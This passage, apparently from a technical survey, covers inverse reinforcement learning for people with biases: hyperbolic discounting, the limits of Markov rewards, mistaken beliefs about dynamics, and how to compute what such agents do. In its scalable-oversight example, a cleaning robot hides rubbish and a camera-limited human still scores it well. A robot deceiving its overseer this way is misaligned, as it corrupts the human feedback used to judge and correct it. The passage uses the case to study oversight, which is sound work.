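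Under the usual assumptions, making choices random doesn't give an agent a reason to restrict its own options. The standard Boltzmann planner computes its Q-values as though it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. An entropy-regularised agent prefers to keep its options, since a state with two equally good actions is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than a state with only one of them. An agent that foresaw its own random slips could value a restriction, but giving it that foresight would mean changing the planner.

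The contract is a fair test because a reward inferred from behaviour can still predict choices correctly after an action is removed. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate how well an agent would do if it chose again from a smaller set of actions. They also prove that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the observed environment, without recovering the true reward. Both results assume the person is an entropy-regularised maximiser with exponential discounting. For such a customer, the copy would correctly predict the response to the contract, so its failure here comes from the bias.

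The copy can also exercise when the real agent would not. Suppose there is a 7 per cent chance that the benefits of exercise last for a second step. At the gym door, the real agent gives the possible second benefit a weight of 1/3, so it values exercising at −16 + 15 + 0.07 × 10 = −0.3 and goes home. The copy gives that benefit a weight of 0.81, so it values exercising at −28 + 27 + 0.07 × 24.3 = 0.7 and stays to exercise. The extra cost of 12 corrects the copy's discounting only for a single benefit that arrives one step later.

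Transfer is difficult even when the person is rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of planners, a reward inferred under one set of dynamics may have different optimal policies from the true reward under another. The usual remedy is to observe the person in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning algorithm choose the dynamics for the next demonstration. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn an equally transferable reward. Their main guarantees assume an entropy-regularised expert, and the extension to other experts adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. In the gym example, observing more environments reveals the problem but doesn't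 solve it, because no single reward makes an exponential maximiser both refuse the ordinary membership and sign the contract.

### Letting the reward depend on the options

A defender of reward design could let the reward depend on which actions are available. Applying the construction again to the binding contract gives a reward for signing of

1 − 0.9 × (−1) = 1.9

and leaves the reward for exercising at −28. The new copy values the contract at 1.9 − 25.2 + 24.3 = 1, as the real agent does. If the gym enforces the contract only with probability p, the required reward for signing is −1 + 2.9p.

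Skalse and Abate call a reward of this kind modal, because it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. It takes the environment's dynamics as a third input, alongside the state and the action. Their standard example is the instruction to remain able to return to the starting state, which an agent can obey without ever going back. They prove that in any one environment, an ordinary reward can rank all policies exactly as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward can do so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the dynamics never changes the ranking.

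The gym's modal reward works, but to calculate the 1.9 the modeller must first work out what a sophisticated hyperbolic agent would do under the contract, so the reward adds nothing to the prediction. The reward also no longer measures what happens to the person, who pays the same fee of 1 in both gyms.

Some people may dislike having a temptation within reach, and a reward that depends on the available options could describe them. In this example, the dislike would be worth 2.9. If the benefit of exercise is 28 instead of 30, the hyperbolic agent still signs, but the difference between the two signing rewards rises to about 3.1. A theory of temptation would have to explain that change, whereas the hyperbolic model predicts it from the original rewards and a single discount parameter.

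### Getting the person's preferences wrong

The copy also ranks plans differently from the person, even in the gym where it reproduces their behaviour:

| Plan | Value to the person at the start | Value under R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 1 | −1.9 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Buy and go home | −1 | −1 |

The copy ranks the person's favourite plan last. Because of mismatches like this, Skalse and Abate think it isn't enough for a reward to make the right policy optimal. They require it to rank all policies correctly, because in a complex environment a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

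An assistant that used R′ to decide what was good for the person would advise against the contract. One could defend this advice, since the person at the gym door does prefer to go home, and it isn't obvious that the earlier preference should win. But R′ also misrepresents the person's preferences at the door. Suppose the gym has a machine that removes all the effort of exercising, at an immediate cost equivalent to 22 units of reward. At the door, the assistant values exercising with the machine at −22 + 27 = 5, which is better than going home or exercising without it, so it pays for the machine. But the effort really reduces the person's reward by only 16, so the person would prefer ordinary exercise to the machine, by 6 at the door and by 3 from the start.

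The naive agent buys a gym membership because it wrongly believes it will exercise. Its Q-value for buying is 1, and its best Q-value at the gym is 0, for going home, so the construction assigns buying a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1, although the true reward is −1. An assistant that relied on the inferred reward would count each unused membership as a success.

### What a Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask more generally which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they find tasks that no such reward can express.

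In one example, an agent moves between two states and has the same two actions in each. The task is to use a different action in each state, and two policies do this. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states. Using the same action in both states is then also optimal, although the task forbids it. Similarly, a reward cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because it can favour a particular direction but not consistency itself.

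Abel and colleagues found these failures in nearly every variation of an experiment on small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. For each variation, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies and tested whether each set had a suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Their test runs in polynomial time and returns a suitable reward whenever one exists. It requires every acceptable policy to beat the unacceptable ones that differ from it in a single action.

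A modeller can still copy one person's policy in one environment, as R′ shows, but these results matter for a whole class of policies, such as all sophisticated policies. At Skalse and Abate's crossroads, one sophisticated policy turns right and would take the 1 at the second junction, and another turns left and holds out for the 2. Under an ordinary reward, an action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whatever the agent plans to do elsewhere. A reward that makes both policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to turn right while planning to hold out for the 2, which no sophisticated agent would do. Such exact ties are rare, though.

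Another of Abel and colleagues' theorems matters more in practice. It shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. They conclude that a designer must know exactly which environment the agent will face. The ordinary gym and the binding contract illustrate the same problem.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences instead of policies. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The paper proves that a person's preferences over uncertain sequences of events fit this description exactly when they satisfy five axioms.

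The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two prospects.
- **Transitivity:** the person's preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

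The fifth axiom concerns time. Suppose the same event t happens before either of two prospects, A and B. The difference in value between them must then shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on the event but not on the prospects:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues don't apply their axioms to hyperbolic discounting, but doing so is easy. A hyperbolic discounter who ranks prospects by their expected discounted value satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth in the following example. Let A be exercising at the gym and then enjoying the benefits, let B be going home, and let t be buying a membership. At the gym door, A is worth −1 and B is worth 0, a difference of −1. Before the purchase, buying and then doing A is worth 1, and buying and then doing B is worth −1, a difference of 2. The fifth axiom requires the second difference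 to be γ(t) times the first, so γ(t) would have to be −2, but a discount factor can't be negative. Replacing the constant discount factor with a more flexible one doesn't solve this, because the axiom already lets γ(t) vary from one event to another.

In 2022, Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh proposed a simpler condition than the fifth axiom, which is that putting the same event before two prospects never changes which one the person prefers. Given the first four axioms, the two are almost the same. A preference reversal directly violates the simpler condition.

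The first four axioms alone guarantee a reward, but it may depend on the entire history so far. Such a reward is enough for a resolute hyperbolic discounter, whose reward only needs to depend on the date, but not for a naive or sophisticated one, whose ranking of complete histories changes as discounting restarts from each new present.

Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by separating a person's goals from how the person pursues them. Their theorem is only about the goals, which may be consistent even when people pursue them badly. This is a reasonable defence of the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't help someone who wants to model biased behaviour by changing only the reward. Hyperbolic discounting should be modelled in the planner if it is a defect in how people pursue their goals. If it is instead part of the goals, those goals violate the fifth axiom and no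 Markov reward can express them.

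## Biases that come from wrong beliefs about how the world works

People with consistent goals and ordinary exponential discounting can still choose badly if they are wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, argue that such a person's actions can be close to optimal under the dynamics the person believes in, which they call the internal dynamics, and still turn out badly under the real ones. One of their examples is a classic experiment on projectiles, which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. A driver who makes this mistake may skid on an icy road despite wanting to avoid a crash.

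### A short path past a pit

Suppose a walker can go home by a safe path worth 5 or by a short path worth 10, but on the short path the walker may fall into a pit worth −20. The real risk of falling is 0.4, but the walker believes it is 0.1.

| | Risk of falling | Value of the short path | Value of the safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dynamics | 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 | 5 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 5 |

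The walker takes the short path, which is worth 7 less than the safe one.

An IRL program that uses the true dynamics can explain this choice only through the reward. Suppose the program is given the value of each path to someone who gets home, and only the value of the pit, x, is uncertain. The short path is at least as good as the long one only if 6 + 0.4x is at least 5, so the program must infer that x is at least −2.5. The Boltzmann rule makes the error larger. With α = 1, the walker takes the short path with probability 0.88. Under the true risk, only x = +2.5 gives that probability, so the program would infer that the walker enjoys falling into the pit.

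An assistant that relied on this reward would have no reason to warn the walker. A warning is really worth 7, but if the pit is valued at −2.5, the two paths are equally good, and if it is valued at +2.5, taking the safe path loses 2.

A modeller could instead leave the pit at −20 and add a bonus of 9 for taking the short path. The resulting copy of the walker makes the same choice as the walker for this pit, but not if the pit worsens to −30. The walker then values the short path at 9 − 3 = 6 and still takes it, while the copy values it at 6 − 12 + 9 = 3 and takes the safe path. A sign giving the real risk would make the walker switch to the safe path, but it would not change the copy's choice, because the copy already uses the real risk.

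### Inverse soft Q-learning

Standard IRL fixes the dynamics and fits the reward. Reddy and colleagues fix the reward and fit the dynamics. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes an entropy-regularised agent whose Q-values satisfy

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

where T is the internal dynamics and V(s) is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), as before.

The usual way to learn dynamics from data is to record what happened after each action and train a model to predict it. This would recover the real dynamics, because the record contains the outcomes that occurred and not the ones the person expected. Only the person's choice of action carries information about those expectations. The algorithm therefore works back from actions to Q-values, and from Q-values to beliefs:

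1. Record the person's actions on several tasks with known rewards.
2. Give each task its own Q-function, but use the same internal dynamics T for all of them.
3. Calculate how likely the Q-functions make the recorded actions.
4. For each state and action, calculate the soft Bellman error δ(s,a), which is the difference between the two sides of the equation above. If δ is zero everywhere, the Q-function is exactly what a person with beliefs T would have.
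5. Adjust the Q-functions and T together to minimise −Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)².

The first term in step 5 rewards a good fit to the person's actions. The second term penalises Q-values that don't follow from the known rewards and a single set of beliefs, and the constant ρ sets the size of the penalty. When states are continuous, the algorithm can't check δ everywhere, so it checks a sample of states that a random policy visits. It also assumes that the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

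The pit example shows why the modeller needs to know the rewards. If q is the walker's believed risk of falling in and x is the value of the pit, taking the short path shows only that 10(1 − q) + qx is at least 5. This could be true because the walker thinks the risk is low or because the pit is harmless. Once the modeller knows that the pit is worth −20, the choice shows that q is at most 1/6, and taking the short path with a frequency of 0.88 gives q = 0.1. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle run without known rewards, but that this usually made the correct internal dynamics too hard to learn. The method therefore depends on tasks in which the person's aim is clear, such as reaching a marked target.

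Even with known rewards, several internal dynamics may explain the same actions. Reddy and colleagues use two regularisers to narrow them down. One is to observe the person on many tasks. If the only task is to reach one target, the algorithm may infer that the person expects every action to lead straight there. But if the person presses the same button while heading for targets on opposite sides, the algorithm has to infer one expected effect of the button that fits both cases.

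The other regulariser, the action intent prior, assumes that people may confuse one action with another but don't expect anything that no real action could bring about:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a), summing over all actions b

Here P is the real dynamics and f(b|s,a) is the probability that a person who takes action a in state s intends the real effect of action b. This model suits someone who has mixed up the buttons on a controller. It would not suit the walker, because every mixture of the two real paths has two falls for every three successful short cuts, while the walker expects one fall for every nine successful short cuts.

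### Scrambled buttons and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. They scrambled each user's idea of what the four movement buttons did in a 7 × 7 grid, where any square could be the target. The algorithm saw 1,000 failed or clumsy attempts at each training task. Its estimate of the user's beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. The algorithm did much better when the scrambling was the same in every square than when it varied between squares. The action intent prior helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere and had mixed effects when it varied.

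Another simulated user had to steer a moving point to a target. The arrow keys set the point's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its velocity and that inertia did not exist, so the user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues also used the grid to test reward inference. They ran a standard IRL algorithm on the scrambled user's behaviour, trained a policy on the inferred reward, and measured how much true reward the policy collected. IRL failed when it assumed the real dynamics but inferred accurate rewards when it used the learned internal dynamics. A variant of an older method that estimates rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

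These results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true. To test whether those assumptions describe real people, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. After a short practice, each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants.

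The researchers represented the players' beliefs as a weighted mixture of 100 random settings of the game's physics. The best fit was a game that ran more slowly than the real one. A slower game has weaker forces, which is consistent with players crashing often, as though they underestimated gravity.

The assistance used this model to infer where the player expected each button press to take the craft, then chose the thruster that would bring it closest to that state under the real physics. This required no information about where the player wanted to land. With assistance, participants landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), both with p < 0.0001. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between actions more often, at 84 actions per minute instead of 18.

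The study shows that modelling mistaken beliefs can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players held those beliefs. Assistance lowered the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped anyone, and no group played a slower game without assistance. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly could also play as though the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The fitted beliefs were also very simple. Of the seven adjustable physics parameters, only game speed mattered much, and the researchers say a richer model would need better regularisation.

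### Beliefs about things the person cannot see

In the examples so far, the person knows the current state and is wrong only about what will happen next. Often people also have to guess the current state. Cognitive scientists model this with a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives imperfect clues and maintains a probability for each possible state. Rawat and Rust connect IRL to Bayesian Theory of Mind, a line of this research that treats people as planners who may be acting on false beliefs. They also describe a method that models people as facing a penalty for acquiring information. It infers both the reward and the penalty from their choices, so it can treat ignorance as a result of limited attention.

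*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers an agent's beliefs and rewards together. Its simulated animal looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour of each box gives an unreliable clue about whether it contains any. The animal loses 0.3 units of reward for opening a box and 0.2 for each move. It plans sensibly but is wrong about the rates at which food appears and disappears. For example, it believes that food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per step, when the true figure is 0.15.

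Given a guess about the rates the animal assumes and the penalties for its actions, the method works out what the animal probably believed at each moment. It then changes the guess to make those beliefs and the observed actions more likely, and repeats both steps. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close but not exact. The inferred animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated one did, but a higher inferred penalty for opening a box compensated for this. The two behaved almost identically, which shows that different combinations of beliefs and rewards can produce nearly the same behaviour.

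Wu and colleagues did not need to know the rewards in advance because they already knew the structure of the task and had only a few parameters to estimate. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to continuous movement and describe their agents as "rational but not optimal". They trained a neural network to act well under every combination of beliefs and rewards in a chosen family, then searched for the combination that best explained an agent's movements. In a simulated task in which an agent steers towards a briefly visible firefly, 500 short trajectories were enough to estimate the agent's parameters closely. Both studies validated the method on simulated agents that fitted its assumptions and left tests on real animals for later work.

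Recent research has extended the idea to a person's beliefs about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers someone judging an AI system from incomplete observations. It represents the person's judgement of an observation as a sum of the rewards for events, each weighted by the discounted number of times the person thinks the event happened.

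Suppose a camera shows a person a tidy room after a robot has cleaned it. The person thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the robot threw the rubbish away, which is worth 10, and a 0.1 chance that it hid the rubbish, which is worth −10. The person therefore scores the robot 8. If the robot did hide the rubbish, a program designed as if the person knew this will calculate that hiding rubbish is worth 8. A program that is given the person's beliefs gets a correct equation for the two rewards, and another observation with different odds would let it solve for both.

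Beliefs also change with experience, which Reddy and colleagues' method does not allow for. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that their work and similar studies assume a fixed human policy, and instead tries to infer the reward of a person who is still learning. The walker, for example, may stop using the short path after a few falls. Someone who averaged over the whole period would infer that the walker moderately liked the pit, although the walker's opinion of it never changed.

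### Illusion of control and optimism

Fitting a separate probability for every outcome requires a lot of data. A modeller who knows what kind of mistake people make can use a formula with one parameter instead. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give two such formulas in *Human irrationality* and use them to simulate biased people, on whom they test reward inference.

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over random events. Chan and colleagues represent it by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

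Pₙ(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″|s,a)ⁿ, summing over all next states s″

With n = 1 the beliefs are correct. As n grows, the person becomes certain that the most likely outcome will happen, and as n approaches 0, every possible outcome seems equally likely.

For optimism, the distortion depends on how good each outcome is:

P_ω(s′|s,a) ∝ P(s′|s,a) × exp(ω[ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ])

A positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely, a negative ω describes a pessimist, and ω = 0 gives correct beliefs.

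Either formula can explain the walker. The believed risk falls from 0.4 to 0.1 if n is about 5.4 or if ω is about 0.06. Raising the real risk to 0.5 would distinguish the two. The illusion of control has no effect when two outcomes are equally likely, so a walker with that bias would believe the correct risk and take the safe path. The optimist would believe the risk is 1/7, value the short path at 5.7, and still take it.

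If the pit gets worse, from −20 to −30, the optimism formula lowers the optimist's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to about 0.06 and raises the value of the short path from 7 to 7.7. A deeper pit probably wouldn't attract more walkers, so the formula can be only a rough description, at least for large losses.

Optimism also violates inverse soft Q-learning's assumption that a person has the same internal dynamics in every task. An optimist's beliefs depend on the rewards, so they change whenever the target moves. Observing more tasks normally helps the algorithm, but here it would mean fitting a single set of beliefs to a person whose beliefs differ between tasks.

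### Discounting as a belief about risk

Wrong beliefs can also produce behaviour that looks like impatience. Someone may give future rewards full weight but believe that each step has a probability 1 − γ of being the last, with no reward afterwards. This person values the future at γ times what it would be worth if it were certain to arrive, as in the Bellman equation with discount factor γ. A γ of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to believing that there is a 10 per cent chance of termination at each step. The myopic student with γ = 0.3, who watches a film instead of studying, could equally be a patient student who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the exam won't take place. Confirming the exam would persuade the patient student to study, but not the myopic one.

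If people discount because of such risks, the risks must be larger than the risk of dying. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in people and animals. They suggest further causes, including perishable rewards and the opportunity cost of waiting. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, suggest instead that people discount according to the risk they perceive, which may be much higher than the real one.

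A constant, known risk gives only exponential discounting. An uncertain one can give the hyperbolic curve, as Sozou showed in 1998 in an argument that *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains for general readers. Suppose a reward disappears at a constant rate λ, called the hazard rate. The chance that it is still there after a time t is e^(−λt). If the person doesn't know λ but thinks that low values are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is

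d(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

The curve flattens because rewards with a low hazard rate are the most likely to survive a long wait. For long delays, the average therefore depends mostly on the low rates, under which waiting longer adds little risk. Other distributions give other curves. Tannira and Bettencourt use a gamma distribution with shape parameter n, which gives (1 + kt/n)⁻ⁿ. This is the standard hyperbola at n = 1 and approaches exponential discounting as n grows and uncertainty about the hazard rate disappears.

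This derivation explains why discounting looks hyperbolic at one moment, but not why people reverse their preferences. If the reward is still there after a time s, a high hazard rate has become less plausible. Bayes' rule gives the person a new exponential distribution with a lower mean, k/(1 + ks), so the weight on a reward t steps later becomes

1/(1 + kt/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + t)) = d(s + t)/d(s)

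This is the original weight for that date, divided by a number that is the same for every date. It meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency, so the person keeps to the original plan.

Thaler's apple example shows the difference. With k = 2 per day, the person, like the hyperbolic discounter, plans to wait one more day for a second apple when the choice comes in a year. After 365 days without a mishap, the expected hazard rate has fallen from 2 to 2/731 per day. Two apples tomorrow are now worth 1.995, so the person still waits. In the gym example, where k = 1, one safe step raises the weight on the next step from 1/2 to 2/3. Exercising is then worth −16 + 20 = 4 at the gym door, so the person goes in, as the resolute agent does.

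A reversal would require the person to ignore the evidence and return to the original estimate of the risk every day. A daily change in the hazard rate wouldn't justify this, because if the rate takes a new, independent value at each step, the average chance of surviving any step is the same and discounting is exponential. The curve is hyperbolic only if the hazard rate persists, and in that case survival is evidence about the rate.

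Learning while waiting for a reward can also produce what looks like a reversal. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) cites work by McGuire and Kable on people who wait for a reward without knowing when it will come. Suppose someone can take 1 now or wait for a reward of 3, which will arrive at the next step or never, with equal probability. Waiting is worth 1.5 on average, so the person waits. If the reward doesn't arrive at the next step, the person knows it never will and takes the 1. The person has followed the best plan throughout, though an observer who didn't know about the uncertainty might see a loss of willpower.

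### Noisy foresight

Gabaix and Laibson's own explanation does produce reversals. They describe a person who is perfectly patient but finds it harder to imagine rewards that are further away. The person imagines a reward of true value u and gets an estimate that is correct on average but has a random error. The variance of the error is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay t. The person also knows that rewards of this kind have a mean value of μ and a variance of v. The best guess combines the two:

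expected value = μ + D(t) × (estimate − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

Estimates become less reliable as the delay grows, so a sensible person relies on them less and the guess moves towards μ. If μ is 0, the average guess is D(t) × u, the same value a hyperbolic discounter would give the reward. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who doesn't know about the noise and fits a discount function to these people's choices will recover D(t), even though nobody is discounting.

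They illustrate this with a driver who notices a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would cost 2, and hitting the pothole would cost 4. Most potholes are minor, with an average cost of 1 and a variance of 1, and the error in judging this one has a variance of 9. The average driver therefore expects a cost of 1 + 3/10 = 1.3, which is less than the cost of swerving, and drives on. The driver cares about damage a few seconds away but underestimates how bad it will be.

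Reversals occur because foresight improves as the rewards get closer. In the apple example, suppose that α is 2 per day, μ is 0, v is 1, and a person's errors about the two rewards are independent. A year ahead, 51 per cent of people would choose the pair of apples over the single one. When the single apple is available at once, 76 per cent would take it. This reversal is weak because the distant choice is almost evenly split. A hyperbolic discounter with the same curve would always choose the distant pair, and most real people probably would too, since they can see that two apples are better than one without imagining either very clearly. Gabaix and Laibson assume independent errors for simplicity. If people made similar errors about similar rewards, they could compare those rewards more reliably.

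These people also differ from sophisticated hyperbolic discounters in that they never pay to restrict their own choices. They expect to know more later, so they want to keep their options open. They would see no benefit in the gym's binding contract, which the sophisticated agent signs. Gabaix and Laibson note that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that most experiments find little willingness to pay for it. But naive hyperbolic discounters wouldn't pay either, so this evidence counts only against the sophisticated kind.

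The two theories also disagree about what should make people more patient. If impatience comes from poor foresight, it should decrease with experience, time to think and better information. There is some support for this:

- Monkeys that discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging.
- People made more patient choices about work when they had an hour to consider them.
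- Older workers who learned how delaying retirement would raise their Social Security payments were 4 percentage points more likely to be working a year later.

None of these results rules out a true preference for the present. Time to think may also help people resist temptation, and a patient person may retire early because they don't know the rules.

The hyperbolic shape depends on an assumption about the noise. If the error variance grew exponentially with delay, the same model would give exponential discounting. Gabaix and Laibson consider that unlikely, and show that the discount rate falls with delay whenever the variance grows by the same amount or less with each additional unit of delay. The model also makes the more distinctive prediction that a worse-than-average reward should seem more attractive the further away it is. For example, this would happen to a reward with a true value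 of 1/2 if the average were 1. Ordinary discount functions never make a positive reward more attractive as the delay grows.

### Complexity without delay

Enke and colleagues' experiment with "shrunk" money is a problem for all these explanations, because participants' valuations were still hyperbolic with no risk in waiting and no distant future to imagine. In the parallel task with real delays, the researchers told participants to assume payment was certain.

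Enke and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard the calculation is. Fifty dollars shrunk 12 times is worth about $31, and shrunk 84 times it is worth $1.62. People who find this hard give answers that vary too little with the number of steps. They undervalue money that has shrunk a few times and overvalue money that has shrunk many times, which an economist would read as steep discounting at first and shallow discounting later. When the researchers fitted a quasi-hyperbolic model to these answers, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also found a β of 0.85, which would normally indicate present bias, even though the task involved no delays.

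Two further results connect these errors to choices about time. How a person valued shrunk money predicted how they valued delayed money, with a correlation of 0.34. When the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and gave people 25 seconds to answer, choices about delayed money became more hyperbolic, and people's average doubt about their own answers rose from 21.7 to 35.2 per cent.

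The arithmetic result is hard to explain with a model whose planner uses only payoffs, dates and probabilities, since these stayed the same while behaviour changed. A modeller would need to include how the problem was presented, or make the planner's errors depend on how much calculation the problem requires. The result also supports treating the hyperbolic pattern as a mistake. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, report that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who was sure of preferring the earlier reward would have less reason to follow that advice.

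Enke and colleagues argue that models such as Gabaix and Laibson's can't immediately explain these findings, because the noise in them comes from the passage of time. But the models can be adapted by letting t stand for the number of steps in a calculation instead of the length of a delay. The same formula then gives a hyperbolic curve for shrunk money. Enke and colleagues found that people's doubts and the spread of their answers both increased with the number of steps, as this version predicts.

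Complexity explains present bias less well. It makes people insensitive to the length of the gap between two payments, but delaying both payments equally leaves that gap unchanged. In choices about delayed money, this delay still lowered the implied annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points. The equivalent change in the shrinking task, adding the same number of steps to both amounts, raised the implied rate by a similar amount. Errors in calculation would therefore tend to hide this form of present bias. A modeller who wants to reproduce it still needs noisy foresight, a failure to learn from survival, or a real preference for the present.

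## Computing what hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents do

A modeller who decides that someone has a preference for the present still has to work out what that person will do. For a task with a fixed end, the modeller works backwards from the last step, much as in an ordinary MDP. Long or open-ended tasks are harder, and algorithms that are all called hyperbolic discounting can produce quite different agents.

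### A report due in four days

Suppose a student has four days to write a report. Writing it gives a reward of −1, −2, −4 or −7 on days 1 to 4 respectively, as other work piles up, and a finished report earns a reward of 14 on day 4. The student discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.4 and δ = 1, so every reward after today counts for 0.4 of its full value, however far off it is.

With β = 1 the student would be an exponential discounter. Writing on days 1 to 4 would then be worth 13, 12, 10 and 7, so this student would write on day 1 and never reconsider. With β = 0.4 the values depend on the day from which the student looks at them:

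| Today | Write on day 1 | Write on day 2 | Write on day 3 | Write on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −1 + 5.6 = 4.6 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 |
| Day 2 | | −2 + 5.6 = 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Day 3 | | | −4 + 5.6 = 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Day 4 | | | | −7 + 14 = 7 |

A naive student takes the best entry in each row as the plan. On day 1 (4.8 against 4.6), day 2 (4.0 against 3.6) and day 3 (2.8 against 1.6), the plan is to write tomorrow. The student therefore writes on day 4, at a cost of 7.

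A sophisticated student works backward from the bottom row. On day 4 the student will write. On day 3 waiting is better, so the choice on day 2 is between writing immediately (3.6) and writing on day 4 (2.8), and the student will write. Waiting on day 1 therefore means writing on day 2 (4.8), which is better than writing immediately (4.6), so the student waits until day 2.

A resolute student, who sticks to the plan made on day 1, also writes on day 2, so this deadline doesn't distinguish the resolute student from the sophisticated one. Lowering the cost on the last day from 7 to 4.5 separates them. Writing on day 4 is then worth 3.8 from any earlier day, so the sophisticated student foresees waiting on both day 2 and day 3. Because waiting on day 1 would now mean writing on day 4, the sophisticated student writes on day 1 instead of day 2, as the exponential student does. The resolute student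 still writes on day 2 and the naive one on day 4.

The same calculation works in any episodic MDP, but the program has to keep two numbers where ordinary backward induction needs one. Let W(s) be the value of the agent's future behaviour from state s, without the factor β. Working back from the end, the program

1. chooses the action that maximises R(s,a) + βδ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′), and
2. for that action, sets W(s) = R(s,a) + δ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′).

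On day 2, for instance, the student chooses by comparing 3.6 with 2.8, but the program passes 12 back to day 1. A naive quasi-hyperbolic agent is even simpler to compute. It believes that it will act like an exponential discounter from tomorrow, so the program can solve the ordinary Bellman equation once, use the result as W, and apply only step 1. A truly hyperbolic agent needs more storage because the ratio between successive weights keeps changing. The program can't summarise the future in a single number W, so it has to record the expected reward at each delay separately.

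### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Backward induction requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. Most modern reinforcement learning has neither, and learns Q-values from experience using the Bellman equation, which assumes exponential discounting. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, found a way to keep those methods. They use the fact that a hyperbola is a weighted average of exponential curves:

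1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) and γ running from 0 to 1

This is Sozou's average over hazard rates, with γ in place of the hazard rate. When k = 1, every γ has the same weight. For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic Q-value is the same weighted average of the exponential Q-values. An agent can therefore learn many Q-functions at once, each with its own γ, and take their weighted average.

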